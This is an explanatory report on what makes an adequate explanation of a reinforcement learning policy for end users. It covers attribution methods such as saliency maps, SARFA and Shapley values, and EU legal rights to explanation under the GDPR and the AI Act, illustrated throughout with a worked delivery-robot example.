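# What counts as an adequate explanation of a reinforcement learning policy for end users

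## What does it mean to explain a reinforcement learning policy?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by letting it act and scoring the results. Training produces a policy, which is the rule, usually a neural network, that maps what the agent observes to the action it takes. Such policies play chess and Go better than any person, and engineers use or propose them for robots, self-driving cars, investment and recommendation systems. Many people who work with these agents, supervise them or are affected by their decisions cannot change the underlying model. These people are the end users, and they can usually see what the agent does but not why.

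Explainable reinforcement learning research tries to explain why an agent acts as it does, but the field has no agreed account of what that involves. *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Qing, Liu and colleagues, 2022) found that some researchers measure explainability by how well a person can understand an agent's decision, and others by how consistently a person can predict it. *Explainability in reinforcement learning* (Krajna, Brcic and colleagues, 2022) uses the word to mean a technical understanding of how a model's outputs come from its inputs. A person can have one of these abilities without the others.

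### The basic concepts

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook describes the usual framework, the Markov decision process, in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. At each time step, the agent receives a description of its situation, called the state, and selects an action. One step later, it receives a single number, called the reward, and enters a new state. The state must include everything about the past that makes a difference to the future. In one of the chapter's examples, a robot collects empty drink cans in an office. Its state is its battery charge, high or low, and its actions are to search for cans, wait for someone to bring it one, or go back and recharge. It receives a reward of 1 for each can and −3 if its battery runs flat and someone has to rescue it.

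Training aims to maximise the return, the sum of rewards from now on. Often later rewards count for less:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Here R₁ is the next reward, R₂ is the one after it, and γ, the discount rate, is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, ten points on the fourth step from now count as 7.3, and ten points on the seventh count as 5.3. With γ = 1, rewards are not discounted, and with γ = 0, only the next reward counts.

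What follows an action usually depends partly on chance, so the same choice can bring different returns on different occasions. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) explain in *Principles of Robot Autonomy* that a single run therefore cannot settle how good a policy is, and that the usual measure is the average return over everything that might happen. The Q-value of an action, written Q(s, a), is the average return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. Many agents learn estimates of their Q-values and take the action with the highest estimate.

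The textbook chapter also advises designers to use rewards to specify what they want done, but not how to do it. A chess program, for example, should be rewarded for winning and not for capturing pieces, or it may learn to capture pieces and lose the game. This matters for explanation because the program learns how to win during training, so nobody has written its method down.

A small example, invented for this report and used throughout it, puts numbers on these terms. A delivery robot earns 10 points when it reaches its goal, loses 1 for every step and loses 50 if it falls, after which it gets up and carries on. There is no discounting. The short route takes 4 steps and, on some floors, runs past a flight of stairs. The long route takes 7 steps and never meets stairs. At the stairs the robot falls 10% of the time when it carries a load and 1% of the time when it does not. A 10% chance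 of losing 50 costs 5 points on average and a 1% chance costs half a point, which gives these expected returns:

| Situation | Short route | Long route | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stairs, loaded | 10 − 4 − 5 = 1 | 10 − 7 = 3 | Long |
| Stairs, unloaded | 10 − 4 − 0.5 = 5.5 | 3 | Short |
| No stairs, loaded | 10 − 4 = 6 | 3 | Short |
| No stairs, unloaded | 6 | 3 | Short |

So the best policy takes the long route only when there are stairs and the robot has a load.

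### Why a policy is harder to explain than a classifier

A classifier that sorts photographs into cats and dogs handles one picture at a time and learns from correctly labeled examples. Explaining it mostly means finding what in the photograph led to the label. Krajna and colleagues give three reasons why researchers have built most explanation methods for such models and few for reinforcement learning: rewards arrive late, it is hard to tell which action earned them, and the data points are not independent of one another.

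All of this applies at the fork where the robot's two routes split. The first step earns a reward of −1 on either route, so the immediate reward gives no reason to prefer one. Any fall comes later, and the ten points come after that. When a robot falls, the cause might be the turn it took at the fork, the way it took the last corner, or bad luck. Working out how much each contributed is called the credit assignment problem. The data also depend on the agent's choices, so a robot that starts to avoid stairs early in training collects little further evidence about how dangerous they are.

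Nobody has labelled the long route as the right answer either. It is better only on average. Nine out of ten loaded trips past the stairs end without a fall and earn 6 points, twice what the long route earns, but the tenth ends in a fall and scores −44. Someone who watches a loaded robot make ten trips by the short route has about a one-in-three chance of seeing no fall, and could then reasonably conclude that the detour is a waste of time.

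Printing the Q-values would not fully explain the choice, even though they already take these averages into account, because a Q-value combines every future the agent might meet into one number. The short route past the stairs is worth 1 to a loaded robot, and a perfectly safe route of nine steps would also be worth 1. Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, make the same point with a drone that can fly up to a treasure chest worth 4 points or down along a line of four coins worth 1 each. With a discount rate of 0.95, the Q-values are 3.26 for up and 3.52 for down. The two numbers are close, and neither shows that one route gives its whole reward at the end while the other gives a little at every step.

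Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, prove that the missing information cannot, in general, be recovered after training. Their proof uses a task with two moves. The first takes the agent to an upper or a lower position, and from either position the better second move gives a reward of 2. The starting point therefore has a value of 2 whichever way the agent plans to go, so the value alone does not show which future the agent expects. The theorem covers tasks in which several policies are equally good, and Yau and colleagues conclude that the information has to be collected during training. Anyone can still run the finished policy in a simulator and watch it, but they point out that this shows how the agent behaves now, which can differ from what it learned to expect, for instance when the world has changed since training.

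### Three answers to "why the long way?"

Suppose a user sees the loaded robot turn away from the stairs and asks why it went the long way. One answer is that its choice depended on the stairs and the load. This is useful because it rules out the battery charge and the colour of the floor. But the user still cannot predict what the robot will do at the same stairs tomorrow with nothing to carry, because a much more cautious robot, which took the long way whenever it met stairs or carried a load, would respond to the same two inputs.

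To predict tomorrow's trip, the user needs to know the combination rule, which is how the inputs jointly determine the action. Here, the robot goes the long way if there are stairs and it is loaded, and otherwise goes the short way. Anyone who knows this rule can fill in the last column of the table, but they may still not know what the rule is for. The purpose might be to keep the stairwells quiet, or to prevent the cargo from scratching the banister.

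The third answer gives the purpose: the rewards and consequences that make an action preferable to its alternatives. The short route saves three steps, worth 3 points, but has a one-in-ten chance of losing 50, an average loss of 5. The detour is therefore better by 2 points. A user who knows this can work out things that the combination rule doesn't cover. If padding reduced the penalty for a fall from 50 points to 20, the short route would be worth 4 points for a loaded robot, and the detour would no longer be the better choice. The two routes are equally good if the penalty is 30 points or, with the penalty still at 50, if the risk of falling is 6%. The user can also disagree with the penalty. Someone whose desk is at the foot of the stairs may think that 50 points is far too little for a falling robot.

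In a case this small, a patient user could derive the combination rule from the purpose, because the robot's policy is optimal. Trained networks usually only approximate the best policy, sometimes badly, so a user who reasons from the rewards alone will predict what the robot ought to do, which may not be what it does. The two kinds of knowledge also come from different sources. The designer chose the penalty of 50 and could look it up, but the rule about loads and stairs came out of training, and someone has to extract it from the network.

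Yau and colleagues surveyed the field in 2020 and found that existing methods, mostly adapted from techniques for explaining classifiers, focused on which features of the current situation drive an action and neglected the outcome the agent expects from it. They thought this odd and cited psychologist Bertram Malle's estimate that around 70% of everyday explanations appeal to intentions. That figure describes how people explain one another. It suggests that users will ask for the purpose of an action, but it isn't evidence that a network has intentions in the human sense. For a policy, "what it was trying to do" has to mean something more modest, such as the rewards and later states it learned to expect during training.

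### Kinds of explanation

An explanation can cover one decision or the whole policy. "It took the long way this morning because there were stairs and it had a load" is a local explanation, and the table of all four situations is a global one. For a robot with two yes-or-no inputs, the global explanation is short. A robot that steers by camera could receive more images than anyone could list, so a global explanation of its policy has to leave things out.

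Explanations also differ in when they are produced. A post-hoc explanation, such as a heat map or a sentence, describes the behaviour of a trained network without changing it. Developers can instead train a policy that people can read from the start, such as a short list of rules, a small decision tree or an equation, so that the policy is its own explanation. A surrogate, which is a readable model trained to imitate an opaque one, falls between these two approaches.

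Surveys classify the methods in different ways. Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, divide them into methods that find the features behind single actions, methods that trace behaviour to training experience or to parts of the task such as its rewards, and methods that describe long-term behaviour. Qing and colleagues object that some methods fit two of these categories, and that older schemes taken over from work on classifiers ignore reward and policy. They sort methods by whether they explain the agent's model, the reward, the state or the task. Saulières (2026), in a review of more than 250 papers also titled *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, classifies methods by what they explain and how, and counts 176 works on whole policies, 90 on single actions and only 13 on sequences of actions. None of these schemes corresponds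 neatly to the distinction between inputs, combination rule and purpose. For example, Milani and colleagues put both decision trees and heat maps under feature importance, although a tree shows how the inputs combine and a heat map does not.

### Faithfulness and intelligibility

Any kind of explanation must be both faithful and intelligible. Faithfulness, which many papers call fidelity, is how closely the explanation matches what the policy computes or does. Intelligibility is how well the recipient can understand and use it. A printout of every number in the robot's network would be perfectly faithful but useless. "The robot likes to be careful" is easy to understand but wrong about three of the four situations in the table.

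It can be hard to notice when an explanation is unfaithful to the policy. For example, a surrogate built from the robot's logs in a building where every short route passes stairs might well learn the rule "go the long way when loaded". It would agree with the real policy on every logged trip but be wrong the first time the robot carried a box along a floor without stairs. Milani and colleagues warn more generally that an imitation depends on the situations in its examples, may fail in new ones, and only approximates the policy even when it is good. Policies that are readable from the start avoid this problem because there is no second model to disagree with the first, but a tree with thousands of branches is too large to read in practice.

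Users can notice more easily that an explanation is unintelligible than that it is false. According to *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026), earlier researchers who tried to convey an agent's numerical rewards and costs directly found that people were overwhelmed once the policy and its environment grew complex. The numbers came from the agent itself, so accuracy was hardly the issue. In *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy*, Terra, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) observe that people understand written explanations easily, but that ensuring the text is correct remains a challenge. Milani and colleagues worry most about explanations that are plausible but false, because these may well increase a user's trust without giving any grounds for it.

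One can check whether an explanation is faithful to the policy without knowing who will read it, but whether it is intelligible depends on the reader. Krajna and colleagues illustrate this with a man who has lung trouble and lives near a waste incinerator. Someone who knows his address but little about incinerators needs to hear that burning waste releases particles that reach deep into the lungs. Someone who knows all about incinerators needs only the address. Similarly, a porter who has carried boxes down those stairs for years need only hear that the robot had a load. A visitor who has never thought about it will want to know that a load makes falls ten times as likely, and perhaps also how serious a fall would be.

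## What do end users need an explanation for, and what does the law require?

People who receive an explanation differ in what they know and in what they have to do next. A supervisor who can send the delivery robot back towards the stairs has to decide within seconds whether to do so, while a colleague who shares the corridor with it only has to keep out of its way. A sentence about stairs and loads may be all the supervisor needs but no help to the colleague.

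### Who asks, and what for

| Who | Usual questions | What the answer should let them do |
|---|---|---|
| Operators, who can accept or override the agent's choice | Why this action? Why not the other one? When will it fail? | Decide whether to follow the agent |
| Teammates, who work alongside the agent | What will it do next? When does it do this? | Anticipate it and plan around it |
| People affected by a decision | Why did I get this result? What would have changed it? | Correct an error or contest the decision |
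| Developers, who can change the model | Where does it go wrong, and what in training caused that? | Repair it |

Suppose the supervisor knows that someone put non-slip mats on the stairs this morning. The robot has no input for mats, so it still turns away from the stairs when it is loaded. To decide whether to overrule it, the supervisor needs to know that the detour is meant to prevent a fall. The detour stops being worthwhile if the mats bring the risk of a fall below 6%. Knowing only that the robot responded to the stairs and the load would not be enough to make that decision.

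A colleague who has to meet the robot at one of two doors needs the combination rule to work out which door the robot will use. The size of the penalty for a fall makes no difference.

The explanation people need depends on their complaint. Someone whose parcel was collected late might learn that the robot took the long way because its sensor registered a load. The robot was empty at the time, so the sensor must be faulty, and knowing the inputs was enough to find the mistake. Someone whose desk is at the foot of the stairs thinks the penalty for a fall should be more than 50 points, and can only argue for this after learning what rewards and penalties the robot's designers set.

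Developers can inspect and retrain the network, so they can use information that other people can't. Mishra, Soni and colleagues (2021) stress this difference in *Why?*, which presents PolicyExplainer, an interface that lets people without expertise in reinforcement learning question an agent. Most earlier tools were for debugging. For example, DQNViz displays a network's training from an overview down to single stages, and DRLViz displays an agent's internal memory. Neither display is useful to a doctor who has just received a drug recommendation.

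PolicyExplainer answers three questions about an agent: why it takes an action, why it does not take another one, and when it generally takes the action. Mishra and colleagues chose the first two because earlier research had found that people ask intelligent systems these questions most often, and the third because much-cited work on explaining policies treats it as important. The program trains a decision tree, a branching series of simple tests, to imitate the policy. It then uses the tree to identify which features, and which ranges of their values, lead to the action. In one test case, an agent recommends drugs for HIV patients, and the features include the number of infected immune cells and the strength of the immune response.

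So a doctor who asks "why this drug?" learns which conditions the patient meets. These conditions are part of the combination rule, or at least of the tree's approximation of it. But the doctor may have wanted to know what the drug should achieve over the coming months that another would not. The interface also displays expected future rewards, but the answer to the doctor's question comes from the tree. The wording of a question doesn't show which of the three answers the user wants.

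Mishra and colleagues based the design on published papers and a survey of three reinforcement learning researchers, each with at least four years' experience. They tested the finished system on non-experts and interviewed practitioners about it, but the initial requirements came from people who build agents. That may be why the three questions do not include "when will it fail?", which arguably matters most to an operator.

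### What should any explanation be like?

Some researchers have proposed requirements that apply to explanations for any user. In *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015) worked with a program that sorts messages by topic and learns from its user's corrections. They proposed four principles for its explanations: be iterative, be sound, be complete, and do not overwhelm. An iterative explanation comes in small pieces, so that people learn about the system as they use it. A sound explanation contains nothing false about the model, and a complete one leaves nothing out. "It went the long way because there were stairs and it had a load" is sound but incomplete, because it does not cover the other three situations the robot can encounter.

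The last two principles conflict when a policy is too large for a short table like the robot's. Iteration partly resolves this conflict, since the system can give a short answer first and more on request. Similarly, PolicyExplainer lets users choose which conditions to look at when several different ones lead to the same action. But a user who stops after the first answer has an incomplete explanation and may not realise it.

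In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (2013), Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues varied the explanations that people received from a music recommender. Completeness did more than soundness to improve people's mental models, or their ideas of how the system works. Very unsound explanations made people work harder and lose trust in what they were told. This suggests that simplifying each part of an explanation a little does less damage than leaving parts out. But a music recommender is very different from a policy whose choices bring rewards many steps later, so the result may not carry over.

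In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2019) reviewed what philosophers and psychologists had learned about everyday explanation. He found that it is contrastive, meaning that people who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of something else. If a robot takes the long way, a user who asks why it didn't take the stairs needs an answer about falling, while a user who asks why it didn't wait for the lift needs a different answer. Everyday explanation is also selective, since people cite only one or two of many causes, and social, since they choose those causes according to what the listener already believes.

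Miller also concluded that people find causes more satisfying than probabilities. This is a problem for reinforcement learning, because only the probability of a fall justifies the detour. People would like the answer "because it would have fallen", but it is probably false, since most loaded robots get past the stairs without falling.

These findings describe what people expect from one another, but they do not show that explanations of this kind lead to better decisions. Selection can also go wrong when the explainer has something at stake. For example, a company defending a decision may choose the cause that is hardest to argue with instead of the one the listener is missing.

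*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), by Phillips, Hahn and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives a similar list. A system should give evidence or reasons for its outputs, its intended audience should be able to understand them, and they should correctly reflect how the system reached the output. The second and third principles correspond to intelligibility and faithfulness. The fourth, knowledge limits, is that a system should operate only under the conditions it was designed for and only when it is confident enough in its output. In one of NIST's examples, a program that identifies birds should reply that it cannot find a bird when given a picture of an apple.

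Most policies cannot give a reply like that unless their developers add it. A policy network returns an action for every input, even one unlike anything in its training. Its Q-values for a flooded staircase would look just as precise as those for a staircase it has gone down a thousand times. An operator could therefore receive a sound answer to "why?" when the policy's estimates are worthless.

### The right to an explanation under data protection law

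None of these principles is binding, but some people in the European Union have a legal right to an explanation. The rules apply to any automated system that does a certain kind of job, whether or not it uses reinforcement learning.

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, people can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions about them that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, interpreted this phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22, 27 February 2025). In that case, a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month, relying on an automated credit assessment by the company Dun & Bradstreet.

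Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and sent her a score indicating very good credit. Yet the assessment behind the refusal had apparently found her not creditworthy. The company argued that trade secrecy meant it did not have to tell her more. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the company had broken the law, but the city of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling, and CK sued again. An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought she should receive at least the data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor and the intervals within which different data received the same value. So that she could check this information, the expert also wanted the company to provide a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

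The Court of Justice of the European Union held that CK was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. The Court reasoned that people cannot properly exercise their GDPR rights to contest an automated decision and express their point of view on it unless they understand the reasons for it. Sending them a complex formula, such as an algorithm, or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. A company also cannot use the complexity of its system as a reason to refuse an explanation. If Dun & Bradstreet's real assessment differed from the one it sent CK, the company must explain how it reached the real one.

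The judges added that, in a case like hers, the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. This is a good suggestion, though not a requirement. A list of inputs does not distinguish the delivery robot from the overcautious robot, which takes the long way whenever it has a load or meets stairs. But "Without the load, it would have used the stairs" is true only of the delivery robot. If the user also learns that the delivery robot would have taken the short route on a floor without stairs, they know its route in three of the four combinations of load and stairs.

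The ruling appears to require some explanation of the combination rule as well as the inputs. The judgment says that people must be able to understand which of their data the system used, which covers only the inputs. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), says that they must understand which data were used "and how". The press release is not binding, but the judgment's own references to procedure and principles suggest that a list of inputs alone would not be enough. The judges did not discuss purpose, meaning rewards and expected consequences, and a credit score hardly raises the issue. If a lender trained a policy to adjust customers' credit limits each month to maximise its long-term profit, a customer could reasonably argue that the profit target is one of the principles applied. No court had to decide this in *Dun & Bradstreet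 Austria*.

Such a policy would also make "different data" ambiguous. The lender could change only this month's recorded income, or it could work out what would have happened if the customer had earned more all year. In the second case, the policy would have set different limits during the year, and the customer might have borrowed and repaid differently. The two calculations can give different answers, so the lender should make clear which one its explanation uses.

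The judges ruled that a company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. They found Austrian law incompatible with the GDPR because it excluded access, as a rule, where access would compromise a trade secret.

### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act of 2024 imposes further duties for systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists stand-alone high-risk uses, such as judging whether someone is creditworthy. AI also counts as high-risk if it is a product covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside safety assessment. The Act calls the company that supplies a system the provider and the organisation that uses it the deployer.

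Article 13 is mainly for deployers. The current text, published as the European Commission's *Article 13*, requires providers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's purpose, its accuracy in tests, the foreseeable circumstances that could make it dangerous or less accurate, and how people can oversee it. They must also cover the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable".

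This comes closest to NIST's knowledge limits, and to the question of when the system will fail. A provider could perhaps satisfy much of it without answering "why?" for any single decision. The "intended purpose" that the instructions must state also differs from purpose as used here. For the robot it would be something like "delivers parcels inside buildings", and an operator could not learn from that how the robot weighs three extra steps against a fall.

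The European Commission's *Article 86* lets people affected by a decision ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. It covers decisions that the deployer bases on output from most systems listed in Annex III. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right exists only where EU law does not already provide it, so CK would probably still rely on the GDPR. Article 86 matters more when a person makes the final decision with a system's help, since the GDPR rule concerns decisions based solely on automated processing.

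The system's role in the procedure is a fact about the organisation, such as whether a manager considered the policy's recommendation or approved it without reading it, and is not one of the three answers to "why". The "main elements" of a decision presumably include the decisive inputs, but it is unclear whether they include the combination rule or the purpose. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that Article 86 must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. If BEUC is right, deployers will often have to explain how the inputs led to the result.

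In July 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk obligations, including those in Article 13, that were due to start on 2 August 2026. Under the amending regulation, reproduced in the non-profit Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), they start on 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone systems in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products. According to the regulation's preamble, on the EU's legal database EUR-Lex, the postponement was due to delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities.

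The amendment postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which include Article 13. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it keeps the general starting date of 2 August 2026. On a literal reading, the right to an explanation is already in force.

The Article 86 right to an explanation may not apply to any system yet. It concerns high-risk systems, and the rules that determine which Annex III systems are high-risk are in Section 1 of Chapter III, which does not take effect until December 2027. Under a revised Article 111, the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems already on the market by then only if the design later changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. Anyone who demanded an Article 86 explanation today would struggle to show that the deployer owed one, and the amendment does not settle whether deployers owe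 one yet.

### Which policies do these rules cover?

A policy falls under the AI Act because of the job it does, however its developers trained it. These are some of the jobs that a policy might have:

| Use of the policy | Article 13 duties start | Article 86 explanation? |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a person is creditworthy | 2 December 2027 | Yes |
| Assigning work on the basis of workers' behaviour or traits | 2 December 2027 | Yes |
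| Safety component in road traffic or power supply | 2 December 2027 | No |
| Recommending drugs, as a medical device that needs outside assessment | 2 August 2028 | No |
| Safety component of a machine, such as a robot | Equivalent rules due by 2 August 2028 | No |
| Playing chess | Never | No |

The right to an explanation under Article 86 can be narrow. Annex III, as published by the Future of Life Institute, covers systems that allocate tasks according to individual behaviour or personal traits. That would include a courier firm's policy that gives the best jobs to riders who rarely refuse one, but might not include a policy that simply sends the nearest rider. Annex III also covers infrastructure, but the law firm Steptoe's guide *EU AI Act Decoded* points out that people cannot use Article 86 for decisions based on safety components in road traffic or in the supply of water, gas, heating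 or electricity. A patient whose doctor follows a policy's drug recommendation also has no right under Article 86 if the software is high-risk only because it is a medical device.

The delivery robot is a machine, and under the 2026 amendment Article 13 no longer applies directly to machinery. The European Commission must instead write corresponding requirements into machinery law. Those requirements could help the supervisor, who will at least receive instructions describing the robot's limits, but they are unlikely to help the person at the foot of the stairs. Article 86 does not cover machinery, and the GDPR right does not apply because the robot's choice of route is not a decision based on that person's data.

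## What do feature attribution methods tell a user?

Feature attribution methods score each of a policy's inputs for its influence on an action, an outcome or a value estimate. If the inputs are the pixels of a screen or the squares of a board, developers usually draw the scores as a heat map, called a saliency map. Attribution gives the first of the three answers to "why the long way?", which is that the robot's choice depended on the stairs and the load. Nearly all the methods change or hide part of the input and measure the effect on the policy's output. They differ in what they change or hide and which output they measure, and a user who doesn't know both can easily misread the scores.

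### Gradients and blurred patches

Early work on game-playing agents mostly used gradients. Close to any particular input, a network's output behaves almost like a straight line:

Q(s, a) ≈ w · s + b

Here s is the list of pixel values on the screen, b is a constant, and w contains one weight per pixel. Each weight is the rate at which the Q-value changes as that pixel gets brighter. A gradient saliency map is a picture of w. It takes little compute, because one backward pass through the network gives all the weights. It also has an exact meaning, since the highlighted pixels are those where a small change would affect the Q-value most.

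Such maps are hard to read. Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, show one for an agent that plays Ms. Pacman, a maze game in which the player eats pellets and avoids ghosts. The agent is about to go right, and the map highlights a vague region of the maze without showing which objects matter. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, attribute the difficulty to gradients describing changes that can't happen in the game, such as a few scattered pixels becoming slightly brighter. Similarly, the delivery robot either has a load or doesn't, so users don't need to know how a one per cent change in that feature would affect what it does.

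Greydanus and colleagues hide part of the picture instead. Their method, perturbation saliency, blurs a small round patch of the current frame, so that a ball in that patch, for example, no longer has an exact position. It then runs the network on the blurred frame and compares the outputs:

S = ½ ‖π(I) − π(I′)‖²

I is the original frame, I′ is the blurred one, and π is the set of raw scores the network gives the possible actions before it converts the scores into probabilities. The method squares the change in each action's score, adds up the squares and halves the total. Repeating this at every fifth pixel in each direction produces a full map, which requires 256 blurred copies of an 80-by-80 frame. These agents also estimate their expected return, and the same procedure produces a second map for that estimate.

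A grey square would be simpler than a blur, but the network may react to its edges and colour. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (2021) compares four methods that follow this basic approach. One of them, RISE, covers the picture with many random masks instead of blurring one patch at a time.

Greydanus and colleagues used their maps to correct their own reading of a Pong agent that beat the built-in opponent more than 95% of the time. After watching it play, they thought it lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed at the top. The maps showed that, while the agent lined up the winning shot, its choice depended on little except the position of its own paddle. Blurring the ball made hardly any difference. They concluded that, because the ball and the opponent move so predictably, the agent had learned a precise series of moves that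 beats this particular opponent. A user could not have learned this by watching the games. But the method blurs only the current frame, and the agent remembers earlier ones, so a low score for the ball does not prove that the agent ignores it altogether.

### Object saliency and SARFA

People think about a game in terms of ghosts and pellets, not pixels. Iyer and colleagues therefore find the objects on the screen, by sliding a small picture of each kind over it, and then paint out one object at a time in the background colour. An object's score is the change in the Q-value of the chosen action:

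score = Q(s, a) − Q(s without the object, a)

A positive score means the object raises the expected return, as a pellet might, and a negative score means the agent would do better without it. The computation required grows only with the number of objects.

Iyer and colleagues tested whether people could read these maps by showing 40 participants five-second clips of the game, each followed by three frames of object saliency. Half the time the frames came from a different clip, and the participants had to say whether they matched. They were right 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and improved from 56.5% in the first half of the test to 65.5% in the second. So the maps contain information that people can learn to use, though newcomers gained little from them.

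The formula also gives a score of zero to features that affect a choice only by making the alternative worse. A loaded delivery robot at the stairs takes the long route, which is worth 3 points. That route would still be worth 3 without the load or without the stairs, so both features score zero. But the robot takes the long route because the load and the stairs together make the short route worse, and the formula leaves out the short route.

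In *Explain Your Move*, Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019) found the opposite fault in chess, where the older methods highlighted too much. In one position, the chess program Stockfish moves a bishop to trap Black's rook and queen. White's queen plays no part in the trap, but its square is highlighted because removing the queen makes every move worse. One of Black's pawns is also irrelevant to the trap, but removing it makes a different bishop move more attractive. This changes the program's overall preferences, so a map that compares those preferences highlights the pawn.

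Their method, SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution), screens out both. It first converts the Q-values into shares that add up to 1, and takes the share of the chosen action â:

P(s, â) = exp Q(s, â) / Σ exp Q(s, a)

It then removes a feature, which turns the state s into s′, and computes the drop in that share, Δp = P(s, â) − P(s′, â), which Puri and colleagues call specificity. The drop is small for White's queen, because removing it makes all the moves worse together and their shares barely change.

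For relevance, SARFA leaves out the chosen action, works out the shares of the remaining actions before and after the removal, and measures how far they have shifted with a standard quantity called the KL divergence, D. It turns this into a number that falls from 1 towards 0 as the shift grows, and combines the two:

K = 1 / (1 + D)

S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

The last line is the harmonic mean, which is low if either K or Δp is low. Black's pawn gets a low score because removing it reshuffles the other moves.

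SARFA also fixes the problem in the robot example. With stairs and a load, the long route's share is 0.88. It would be 0.08 without the load and 0.05 without the stairs. The robot has only one other action, so the relative shares of the remaining actions cannot change, and K is 1. The stairs score 0.91, the load scores 0.89, and the battery charge scores 0 because it changes nothing. These scores depend on the units of reward. If the designers had measured reward in hundreds of points, the robot would behave identically but the stairs and load would both score about 0.02. Users can compare scores within one map, but the absolute size of the scores means little.

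Puri and colleagues also asked three strong players, all rated above 2200, to mark the pieces that mattered in 100 chess puzzles, and took the majority view. Given one piece that the players marked and one that they did not, SARFA ranks the marked piece higher about 92% of the time. This figure measures agreement with people about chess and does not check what happens inside the program. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) point out in *A Differentiable Atari VCS* that no such check is available for a deep network.

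### Shapley values

All these methods remove one feature at a time, and Puri and colleagues acknowledge that this can go wrong when features depend on one another. For example, when the overcautious robot has a load and meets stairs, removing either the load or the stairs leaves its action unchanged, so a method that compares actions would give both a score of zero.

Shapley values avoid this by considering every combination of features. Lloyd Shapley introduced them in game theory in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a joint effort fairly. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) illustrates them with a parliament of 100 members in which two parties have 49 seats each and a third has 2. No party has a majority alone, but any two have one together. If the parties join a coalition one by one in random order, the second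 to join always creates the majority. Each party comes second in a third of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3, including the party with two seats.

For a policy, the features of the state take the place of the parties:

φᵢ = Σ [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) ]

There are n features, and the sum runs over every set C of features that leaves out feature i. The number of features in C is |C|, and v(C) is the quantity to explain, such as the probability of an action, when only the features in C are known. The first bracket is the share of all possible orders of the n features in which the features in C, and no others, come before feature i. The second bracket is the change in v when feature i becomes known as well.

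Shapley proved that this is the only way to divide the credit that satisfies four axioms. The scores must add up to the difference between knowing every feature and knowing none (efficiency). Two features that always make the same difference must get the same score (symmetry), and a feature that never makes a difference must get zero (nullity). If a policy tosses a coin to decide which of two other policies to follow, each feature's score must be the average of its scores for the two policies (linearity).

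Now suppose that the delivery robot meets the four combinations of stairs and load equally often, and that it has just taken the long way with a load and stairs ahead. Someone who knew neither feature would put the chance of the long way at 1/4. Knowing one of them, whichever it is, raises the chance to 1/2, and knowing both raises it to 1. The contribution of each feature depends on which comes first:

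| Order | Stairs add | Load adds |
|---|---|---|
| Stairs first | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Load first | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.375 | 0.375 |

These scores mean that the robot takes the long way on a quarter of its trips, that it was certain to do so on this one, and that the stairs and the load account equally for the difference. If the battery charge and the colour of the floor vary independently of the other two features, they score zero, so the user can rule them out. For the overcautious robot, the stairs and the load score 0.125 each rather than zero. The user can't tell from either pair of scores whether one feature would have been enough on its own, and Beechey and colleagues themselves warn against reading an agent's internal reasoning into such numbers.

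### Behaviour, outcomes and predictions

A trained network needs a complete input, so anyone who computes Shapley values has to decide how to estimate its output when some features are missing. Beechey and colleagues average the policy's action probabilities over all the states that match the known features, weighted by how often the policy visits each state. This requires no retraining, but it can assign importance to features the policy ignores. In one of their examples, a car follows the arrows on road signs and ignores the distances. It passes two signs, one pointing right with 10 miles to go and one pointing left with 2. The arrow and the distance get equal scores of 0.25, because on this route the distance predicts the car's turns as well as the arrow does.

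The alternative is to fill in the missing features with values from other states, even if those values don't fit the remaining features. The arrow then scores 0.5 and the distance 0, as one might expect, but only because the calculation includes signs the car never encounters, such as one pointing right with 2 miles to go. A user needs to know which version produced the scores, because in the first version a high score means that the feature is informative about the action, not necessarily that the network uses it.

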